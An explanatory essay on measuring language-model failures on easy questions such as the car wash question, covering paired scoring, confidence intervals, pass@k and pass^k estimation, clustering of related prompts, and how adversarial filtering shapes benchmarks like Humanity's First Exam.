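Presence questions, which include the car wash question, were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 was right on 60.6% of runs and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 29.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1%. Because the viral question belongs to an unusually difficult group, its failure rate is a poor guide to how models handle hidden constraints in general.

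HOB also supports the finding about distance. In 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues weakened the misleading detail in two steps without changing the right answer, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres away to a ten-minute walk and then to 2 miles. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then to 84.3%. These models could write some reasoning before answering, so the effect is not limited to immediate answers.

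For 141 of the scenarios, Li and colleagues wrote a version without the constraint. In the car wash version, the user only wants to buy a gift card there, so walking is fine. Average accuracy on these versions was 73.9%, about ten points lower than on the main questions, even though the rule of thumb gives the right answer. Some models apparently recommended driving whether or not the trip required a car.

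HOB can't establish this, because the two versions differ in other ways that a model might respond to. They differ in length by ten words on average, and when the team audited 100 pairs, only 4 met its standard for a minimal change.

### Scoring questions in pairs

*Paired scoring* means scoring a question together with a near-identical one whose correct answer is the opposite. Levesque's Winograd schemas used the same idea. For the car wash, Li and colleagues define a model's *selectivity* as

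S = P(drive when the car is needed) − P(drive when it is not)

A model that always recommends driving has 100% accuracy on the original question, and a benchmark made only of such questions would rank it first. But it also recommends driving on the gift card question, so S = 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always recommends walking gets 0 − 0 = 0, and one that answers by coin flip gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Only a model that always recommends driving to wash the car and walking to buy the gift card gets 1 − 0 = 1.

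Average accuracy over the two questions is (1 + S) / 2, so the model that always drives scores 50%. The difference between the two accuracy figures depends on which mistake the model makes more often:

accuracy on constrained questions − paired accuracy = (rate of needless driving − rate of needless walking) / 2

Needless walking means walking when the car has to come along. If the two mistakes are equally common, accuracy on the original question alone matches the average. It is too high when needless driving is more common and too low when needless walking is. The formula works for any constraint if driving is replaced with the option that the constraint requires.

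### What CORE-100 found

To test this properly, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, one question involves a couch and the other a lamp. A person can carry a lamp but not a couch, so the better option is different.

Human raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios without seeing any model's answer. At least four of five raters had to agree on the better option, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed between versions. The gift card scenario was one of 15 dropped because they failed these checks again after one permitted rewrite.

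The raters also scored each text from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounded. The team had planned to require an average of 4.0, but no scenario that met the other criteria would have passed, so it lowered the minimum to 3.0 before testing any model. The pairs are carefully matched, but some sound a little stilted.

Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. The first two columns of the table give the probability that a model chose the option the constraint requires.

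| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
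| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models followed an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, so each model's accuracy was higher on the constrained questions alone than over both versions (its paired accuracy). The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, which answered 91.6% of the constrained questions correctly but followed an absent constraint in 30.6% of the unconstrained ones, for a paired accuracy of 80.5%.

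The ranking also changed when models were compared by selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 was first on the constrained questions, with a perfect score, but fourth by selectivity. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The confidence intervals of the top five models overlap, so their exact order is uncertain. GPT-5.4's interval, from 0.52 to 0.70, is entirely below those five.

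Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human reference of 0.867. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. They accepted a pair only if at least four of five raters chose the right option in both versions, so the raters' selectivity had to be at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They call the reference optimistic for this reason.

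Selectivity also counts the two kinds of mistake equally, though their consequences often differ. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash doesn't get the car washed. A user who wants advice that works may reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a real constraint, to DeepSeek R1. Paired scoring is more useful for testing whether a model's answer responds to the constraint at all.

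The models again did worst on presence questions. Across all ten models, accuracy on constrained questions was 73% for presence and between 92% and nearly 100% for the other types. When the user asked about walking across the street to have new tires put on the car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem", but their breakdown by model is more encouraging. On the 16 constrained presence scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on every run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right on 96% of runs. GPT-5.4, at 47%, and Llama 4 Scout, at 28%, account for much of the low average. The best models sometimes followed constraints that were absent, but the viral post showed a different failure.

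The study also found a problem with automatic marking. Researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that marks other models' answers as right or wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It marked all 480 correctly when its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the answer to be marked.

The judge then also received a description of the constraint, which was the same for both versions of a pair. It still graded every answer correctly where the constraint applied, but where the constraint was absent, it rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers. An evaluator who trusted those grades would have concluded that the models almost always apply the constraint when it is absent, when the judge was making that mistake.

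### Pointing out a problem and acting on it

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues collected 1,145 prompts about tasks that are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater. The prompts ask for a plan or a calculation and include plenty of numbers. A correct answer has to point out the problem and not go on to provide the plan.

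Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the prompts. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues used adversarial filtering, in which they had a strong model attempt each prompt and kept the ones it failed. If it passed a natural-sounding prompt, they rewrote the prompt to make the problem harder to spot. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fall for such traps in everyday use.

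Some of the failed answers in the study never mentioned the problem, while others mentioned it but carried on with the task, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done with the automatic car wash. GLM-5.1 made the second mistake on 44.0% of the prompts and avoided the trap on 27.1%.

Wu and colleagues also say that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap. That percentage is too high because it leaves out the answers in which the model recognized the trap and refused. With those answers included, the share is below 62%.

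The team then took cases in which four of the models had mentioned the problem but carried on anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. In these cases at least, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when a task called for a calculation. This is weaker evidence about answers that never mentioned the problem, because the team did not ask the follow-up question in those cases.

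Models scored lower on prompts with more numbers, which is consistent with the effect of distance in the car wash question. But every prompt in the set contains an impossible task, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Adding a possible version of each task would show whether a model objects only when it should.

### How newer models answer

After the February test, Opper opened a website where anyone can put a question to many models at once. In a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, which used the original wording, 15 of the 29 models that answered chose driving. This is a much larger share than the 11 of 53 in February, but the two tests used different sets of models, so the increase doesn't show how much any model improved.

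Some models in both tests changed their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed all ten runs in February but now chose driving. GLM-5 had been right on eight of ten but now chose walking. GLM-5's change could easily be chance, since it had already been wrong twice in February. Chance is less likely to explain Claude Opus 4.5's change, but the website may use different instructions or settings.

By then, the models could also find the answer online. Sonar Pro chose driving in the poll and cited Opper's finding that 71.5% of people had done the same, so its vote doesn't show that it can work out the answer unaided. Models can also learn a famous question in training, and IBM's Marina Danilevsky believed this had already happened with the car wash question. If so, not every model had learned the answer, since 14 of the 29 still chose walking, and 21 of the 51 answers that Horrocks collected for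 his May update were wrong.

Three smaller polls from mid-2026 include newer models. In one, also titled *I want to wash my car*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all recommended driving. In another with the same title, GPT-5.5 recommended walking and Grok 4.3 recommended driving. In the third, Opper's *I need to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 recommended driving and Grok 4.3 recommended walking. Claude Fable 5 also recommended driving in that poll and called the question a "fun little logic trap".

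The third poll used slightly different wording, which may have affected the answers. Reasoning settings may matter too. In Horrocks's tests, GPT-5.5 was wrong with reasoning off and right with it on, and Grok 4.3 was wrong on its automatic setting and right on two others. Or both models may fail intermittently, whatever the setting. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because each contains only one answer per model.

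## How should a failure rate be estimated?

If a model answers a question n times and gets c right, the simplest estimate of its failure rate is (n − c) / n. With few runs, this estimate can be badly wrong. In *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model*, de Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024) gave o1-preview a Dutch school-leaving exam in mathematics, and it scored 76 out of 76. On a second attempt, it lost two points on Question 16. When the researchers asked that question 20 more times, o1-preview got it wrong 8 times, so its first perfect score was partly luck. Conversely, it got a question wrong in the next year's exam but answered the same question correctly on 89% of 250 repeats.

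### How much can ten runs show?

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate. The method that produces it should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version, with p̂ = c/n, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. The formula is unreliable when there are few runs. For 9 correct answers out of 10, it gives an accuracy interval of 71% to 109%. For 10 out of 10, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

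The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids both problems. It includes every true rate for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of from p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers | 95% Wilson interval for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 44% to 97% |
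| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

A model that is right on 7 of 10 runs might have a true failure rate as low as one in nine or as high as more than half. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many runs.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares several kinds of interval on simulated test results with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer observations. The Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time at all sample sizes.

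A simple Bayesian method also performed well in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After c correct answers in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c). For 7 correct answers in 10 runs, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 39% to 89%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The main simulations gave this method an advantage because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. With other distributions, it still generally did at least as well as the textbook interval.

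When a model never fails in n runs, the useful number is an upper bound on its failure rate f. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. For ten runs without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, so the five models that were right all ten times in Opper's car wash test may still fail a quarter of the time. Likewise, the models that were wrong all ten times may be right up to 26% of the time.

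Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs with one. A model can easily miss this standard by chance even if its true failure rate is 0.5%, because it then has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

Testers should also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model fails a question 10% of the time, and a tester repeats the question until the model fails, then reports a failure rate of one divided by the number of runs. The reported rate would average about 26% over many such tests, because tests that end early produce very high rates.

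### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced the standard estimator of pass@k, and *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k. In τ-bench, an AI agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a company's rules. Leading agents of the time, such as those built on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 was below 25% on the retail tasks.

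Both measures can be estimated from the same n runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model is right on five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power, which seems just as reasonable, gives a higher figure of (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48.

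The shortcut is too high on average. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 90%, its true pass^4 is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Over many sets of six runs, the shortcut averages 0.723, while the estimator averages exactly 0.9⁴. The error comes from raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power, which makes a lucky result raise the estimate more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* points out, the corresponding shortcut is too low. With one correct answer in six, that shortcut gives a pass@4 of 0.52 instead of 2/3.

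The estimator is right on average, but it can be inaccurate for any one question. With six runs, the estimate of pass^4 can only be 0, 1/15, 1/3 or 1. A question with six correct answers gets a 1, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. These rough values become useful once a tester averages them over many questions.

The estimators also need independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes code evaluations that set n to the number of test cases one program has to pass. Those results all come from a single attempt, so they don't show what would happen if the model tried again. Counting four correct statements in one chatbot answer as four runs would be the same mistake.

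### Why two models with 90% accuracy can differ

Suppose one model always fails the same tenth of the questions, and another fails every question a tenth of the time. Their accuracy is the same, but the other measures are quite different:

| | Always fails the same tenth | Fails every question a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |

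A user of the first model can learn which questions to avoid, and asking those questions again doesn't help. The second model may answer any question wrongly, but several runs will almost always include a correct answer.

A model with average accuracy a has a pass^k between aᵏ and a. Its pass^k is a if it always passes or always fails each question, and aᵏ if all questions have the same failure rate.

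*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. With pass^4 instead of pass^3, the ratio would be 1 for the first model in the table and 0.73 for the second. A model that always fails the same 90% of the questions and always passes the rest would also get a 1, so the ratio means little without the accuracy.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

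Humanity's First Exam extends pass^k to prompt families, each consisting of a seed prompt and three variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times. If cⱼ is the number of correct answers to prompt j, the estimate for one family is

family pass^4 = Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4), for j = 1 to 4

This is the probability that all 16 runs, four on each of the four prompts, are correct. The benchmark's score is the average over its 136 families.

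Small failure rates compound quickly over 16 runs. If each run independently has a 99% chance of being correct, family pass^4 is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. With 99.9% accuracy per run it is about 98%, and with 95% it is only about 44%.

The result also depends on how the failures are distributed. For a model that is right on 99% of runs, family pass^4 is 85% if every prompt has a 1% failure rate. It is about 96% if 1% of prompts, scattered at random, fail on every run, and 99% if those prompts make up whole families.

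This sensitivity makes family pass^4 useful for comparing models that get nearly everything right. In Kelly and colleagues' results, two models that differed by 6.6 percentage points in single-run accuracy differed by 29.4 points in family pass^4. Someone who asks one question once would still get a wrong answer from the weaker model 6.6 percentage points more often, not 29.4.

Family pass^4 is also a poor measure of how badly a model fails. If a model always gets one prompt wrong and the other three right, the family scores zero, the same as if all four were always wrong. Even a prompt that the model gets right on three of six runs reduces its family's estimate to zero. Kelly and colleagues therefore also report the sources of the shortfall. On average, about half came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from intermittent failures.

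One wrong answer among a family's 24 runs lowers the estimate from 1 to 1/3, so refusals and marking errors can have a large effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. If a model judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would score about 95%.

Scores that use different numbers of runs or prompts aren't comparable. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt would score 96% if passing a family required only four correct answers in a row.

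### More questions or more runs?

Most evaluations ask many questions and report an average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. The uncertainty in the average then has two sources, because the questions differ in difficulty and the answers differ between runs. For N questions with K runs each,

variance of the average = (V_questions + V_runs / K) / N

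V_questions measures how much the model's true accuracy varies between questions. V_runs is the variance of a single run on a given question, p(1 − p), averaged over the questions. The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

If the two models with 90% accuracy each answer 100 questions once, both averages have a standard error of 3 percentage points. With six runs per question, the standard error falls to 1.2 points for the model whose failures are all intermittent. It stays at 3 points for the model that always fails the same tenth of the questions, because repeating a question gives the same answer.

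Most models are somewhere in between. Miller works through a case in which the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

For a fixed number of runs, adding questions is at least as good as repeating them, because a larger number of questions reduces both the variance between questions and the variance between runs of the same question. In Miller's example, 600 runs give a standard error of 2.0 points when spread over 600 questions, and 3.3 points when spread over 100 questions run six times each.

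Repeating questions is still useful because writing and checking a new question usually takes more work than running an old one again. A single run per question also can't distinguish consistent failures from intermittent ones, so it can't be used to estimate pass^4.

The choice also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two goals. As the trade publication Executive Gov summarizes them, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on a broader population of similar questions. Differences between questions add no uncertainty to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so enough runs can make it as precise as the tester likes. For generalized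 accuracy, the tester needs more questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between runs. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, each a single token. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. In the example above, V_questions then triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the original temperature. The estimate is therefore no more precise than before, and repeating questions can no longer improve it.

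Average accuracy can also change. If accuracy on such questions is spread evenly from one third to 1, the average is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

### What 30 reruns showed

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores on whole benchmarks change between reruns. They tested 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model to work through a problem), repeating each test 30 times. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy outscored the second-best in only 77% of paired comparisons of single runs. If a study ran each strategy once, there would be about a one in four chance that the better one might not score higher. The best model outscored the second-best in 88% of comparisons.

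Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In several of the cases tested, scores at zero varied at least as much as scores at 0.7. Rounding differences on providers' servers may explain part of this.

Differences between tasks, systems and questions, together with smaller factors such as the amount of text generated, explained about three quarters of the variance in individual answers. Shifts that affected a whole run explained only about 1%, and roughly a quarter remained unexplained.

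Reruns matter more than the 1% figure suggests, because a run's average stays the same when one question changes from right to wrong and another changes from wrong to right. These intermittent failures probably belong to the unexplained quarter. The tasks also included advanced science problems and sonnet writing, so the proportions may be different for questions that people find easy.

### Related questions count for less

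Miller's formula assumes independent questions, but the four prompts in a family test nearly the same thing. If a model finds one of them hard, it may well find the others hard too. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. At ρ = 0 every prompt counts fully. At ρ = 1 a whole family gives no more information than one prompt.

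Groups of related questions can make a score much less precise. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants from each template. The score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as precise an estimate as 13 independent problems.

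On Humanity's First Exam, the correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. Each family has four prompts, so the design effect is between 1.3 and 1.6, and the 544 prompts give about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. Kelly and colleagues take the low correlation as evidence that models rarely fail because they lack a whole ability. Qiu tested one small model on arithmetic, so neither study's correlation is a safe guess for a different test.

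Kelly and colleagues handle the clustering with a *bootstrap*. They draw 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats and keeping all of each family's prompts and runs together, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Keeping families together in the bootstrap widens the margin of error. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the margin on single-run accuracy is ±1.7 points, but treating all 3,264 runs as independent would give ±0.7 points.

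A bootstrap fails when a model succeeds on every family, which is common with human-easy questions. All the redrawn scores are then 100%, so the interval has zero width. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues used a Wilson interval for family pass@4. For a perfect score on 136 families, that interval is 97.3% to 100%.

The bootstrap also underestimates the uncertainty when there are few families. With Qiu's 10 templates, an interval that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. A bootstrap over templates raised this to 85%, well short of 95%. When 40 programming tasks all came from one software project, a bootstrap over projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to draw. Humanity's First Exam has just two families on logical deduction, too few to support a reliable interval for that category by themselves.

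Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-run accuracy, but coverage was as low as 76% for pass@16. Qiu didn't test pass^k, so the correction may not work for it either.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation.

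*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes the simpler rule of declaring no winner if the two models' intervals overlap. This keeps people from reading too much into tiny gaps, and it works when a leaderboard publishes only averages, but it misses many real differences. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 11.8 points, while the question-by-question comparison can detect a gap of 5.9.

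Detecting a small gap between two models still requires many questions. In Miller's example, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires about 969 independent questions. Fewer are enough when both models get nearly everything right. The same formula gives about 430 if the models disagree on only 5% of the questions and each model's answer to a given question never changes. When answers do vary, repeated runs help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

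### Counting reliable questions

An average doesn't show how many questions a model answers reliably. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating that number directly. The method starts from the same uniform distribution that Bowyer and colleagues use, updates it separately for each question, and calculates how many questions probably have a success rate above a chosen threshold.

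In one test, GPT-5.4 nano answered 27 questions that required searching the web. It got 17 right in a single run, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was 6. These numbers measure different things, since a model will usually pass a single run on a question it gets right 60% of the time. The temperature also differed, at 0 for the single run and 1 for the repeated runs.

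The method can also choose which question to run next, based on where another answer would reduce the uncertainty most. On two sets of agent tasks, this needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than treating all questions equally. It had no clear advantage on a set of harmful requests, tested with a threshold of 95%, nearly all of which the model refused reliably. Human-easy questions may be similar for the best models, which get most of them right every time.

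The uniform starting point is a bigger problem for easy questions. After six correct answers in six runs, the method gives only a 52% probability that the success rate is above 90%. If a model answered all 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam correctly on all six runs, the expected number of prompts above that threshold would be only about 284. Such a record would be strong evidence that the model is reliable on most of the prompts, but the method can't use that evidence because it estimates the success rate for each question separately.

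Kher and colleagues suggest that future models share information between questions. Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which take a similar approach by estimating each question's difficulty together with the variation across the whole set.

### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". For human-easy questions, a report should include at least the following:

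- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the reasoning effort, the temperature, and any tools or extra instructions
- how the testers chose the questions, and whether they kept only those that some model had failed
- the number of families, prompts per family and runs per prompt, and whether the testers fixed these numbers in advance
- the number of correct answers to each prompt, so that others can calculate any of the measures themselves
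- single-run accuracy next to pass^k or family pass^4, with the values of n and k
- how much of the shortfall comes from consistent failures and how much from intermittent ones
- a 95% interval and the method behind it, with whole families as the unit if the prompts are related
- for a comparison of models, the average difference on the same questions and its standard error
- how the testers counted refusals, empty answers and answers that hit a length limit, and how often the marking was wrong in a check by hand

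## How are failures turned into a benchmark?

A benchmark needs many questions that models haven't seen, with answers its makers can defend. Kelly and colleagues describe how they turned viral failures into such a set for Humanity's First Exam, including how many questions they discarded.

### From viral posts to new questions

The team began with posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. They sorted the mistakes into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out failures at drawing pictures because they wanted answers that could be marked objectively.

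The five areas proved too broad. The team assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Many of these prompts needed several skills at once. The question "How many red mugs are to the left of the kettle?", for example, involves color, position and counting, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was the problem. The team labelled the skills in the pilot prompts and grouped them into 23 categories, such as counting objects, reordering the letters in a string and working out what an arrow points to.

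In May and June 2026, the researchers wrote new questions for each skill, since models may have learned the viral questions from the web. Each question had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four runs. Reviewers also had to find it simple (the task and the failure are easy to explain), relatable (people can solve it without expertise) and shocking (a failure looks absurd in a model that can do much harder things). This left 321 seed prompts.

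Failures must be shocking to be included, which keeps the test close to its origins on social media. This favors mistakes that people would share, which aren't necessarily the most common or the most harmful.

The team then wrote four variants of each seed prompt by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The correct answer could change, but the skill and the difficulty were supposed to stay the same. In the seed prompt of one published family, the model has to name the color of the second letter of every word in a picture. In the variants, it has to do this for the third letter of each word, every vowel, and the second consonant of every word. The last two also require the model to tell vowels from consonants, so the difficulty may not be quite the same.

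Each variant also had to make at least one of seven models fail (the original five and two newer ones). The team dropped six seeds for which it couldn't find four such variants, leaving 315 families of five prompts.

### From 315 families to 136

| Step | Families left | Prompts left | What the step guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete families | 315 | 1,575 | |
| At least three of four people solve the seed prompt | 251 | 1,255 | Questions that are hard for people too |
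| Quality audit | 136 | 680 | Ambiguity, wrong answers in the key, variants that change the task, marking problems |
| Drop one variant per family | 136 | 544 | A single flawed variant, and families of unequal size |

The four people who tried each seed prompt had not written or reviewed it. In the audit, the team then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families (46%) because the seed prompt or at least two variants had a problem. If only one variant had a problem, the team dropped just that variant.

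If no variant had a problem, the team generally dropped the one that models passed most often. This made the families a little harder for models than dropping one at random would have.

No families remained for three skills: analogies, judging what is likely, and calculating with dates and times. The final benchmark covers the other 20 skills, some with only a few families. Of its 136 families, 79 use pictures.

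### Starting from the trap

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) groups questions by why models fail them. Its 100 questions fall into 20 categories, each built around a different trap. Tang drew the categories from earlier studies, including Opper's car wash test, from online collections of failures, and from some exploratory testing.

For each category, Tang describes the tempting shortcut, why it fails and the knowledge needed to avoid it. The car wash question would belong to "implicit physical constraint", which includes a question about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street. In a question from another category, the user's internet connection is down, and the model has to choose between googling the solution and calling the provider.

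A BrainBench question must be trivially easy for people, contain the intended trap and have one clear answer, but it doesn't have to be one that a model has failed. The final set includes ten questions that all eight tested models always answered correctly, which a filter based on those models' failures would have removed. The set still doesn't represent ordinary questions, because its traps come from known failures.

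Tang did not test the questions on people, and at least one seems less clear than intended. The question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. The official answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there. But a boat that needs repair may not be safe to sail, and its owner might reasonably walk over to ask first.

On three of the questions, none of the eight models ever gave the accepted answer. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but a question whose accepted answer is wrong or debatable would produce the same result. Because each category has only five questions, one faulty question can change a category's score by as much as 20 points.

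BrainBench's measure of consistency is also unclear. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the results list 300 answers per model, which is three runs of 100 questions. The category scores fit three runs too. One model scored 7% in a category, which is possible with 15 answers but not with 50. If there were only three runs, the share of questions that a model "always" got right is higher than it would be with ten.

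A third test, ObviousBench, focuses on small tasks that a program can mark. Kelly and colleagues cite A. Allcock's July 2026 preprint on the test as one of the few earlier works to measure consistency over repeated runs. The project's draft website, *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, lists tasks such as counting characters, changing spellings, ordering items and handling negation.

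ObviousBench scores the answer separately from the format. If a model must reply with only a number but writes "There are 3", it gets credit for a correct count but not for following the instruction. With a single score, this reply would get the same mark as a wrong count.

### What adversarial filtering does to a score

Before Humanity's First Exam, HellaSwag (2019) used adversarial filtering to choose misleading endings for its short scenes. Kelly and colleagues also build on Adversarial NLI (2020), a test of whether one statement follows from another, and Dynabench (2021), a platform for building such tests. In both, people write questions while a model tries to answer them, and look for questions that it gets wrong.

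Filtering saves effort, because a question that every model always gets right can't distinguish between them. But a single failure is enough to get a question into Humanity's First Exam, and five models with four runs each have 20 chances to fail. If every model fails a question at rate f, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)²⁰

| Failure rate on one run | Chance of at least one failure in 20 runs |
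|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | over 99.99% |

A question that models answer correctly 95% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of passing the filter. For a variant, which seven models tried, the chance is 76%. Writers could also replace a variant that no model got wrong, which helps explain why they had to give up on only six seeds.

Models seem to get many of the questions in the final set right most of the time. When Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, 159 of the 544 prompts produced no wrong answers in 108 runs each. At least one model had failed on each of those prompts during collection. The newer models may be better, or the original failures may have been rare.

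Even so, filtering makes failures look more common than they are among the candidate questions. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions. Models fail 0.1% of the time on 900 of them, 5% of the time on 80 and half the time on 20, so the average failure rate is 1.5%. After 20 runs per question, the filter keeps about 18 of the first group, 51 of the second and all 20 of the third. The average failure rate on these 89 questions is 14%, more than nine times the rate on the original 1,000.

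The same filter keeps faulty questions. If the team writes another 20 questions with a wrong official answer, a model that answers them correctly will be marked wrong. Nearly all 20 will pass the filter, and their share will rise from 2% of the candidates to 18% of the final set. An adversarially filtered benchmark therefore needs a careful audit afterwards, and this may be partly why Kelly and colleagues' audit removed so many families.

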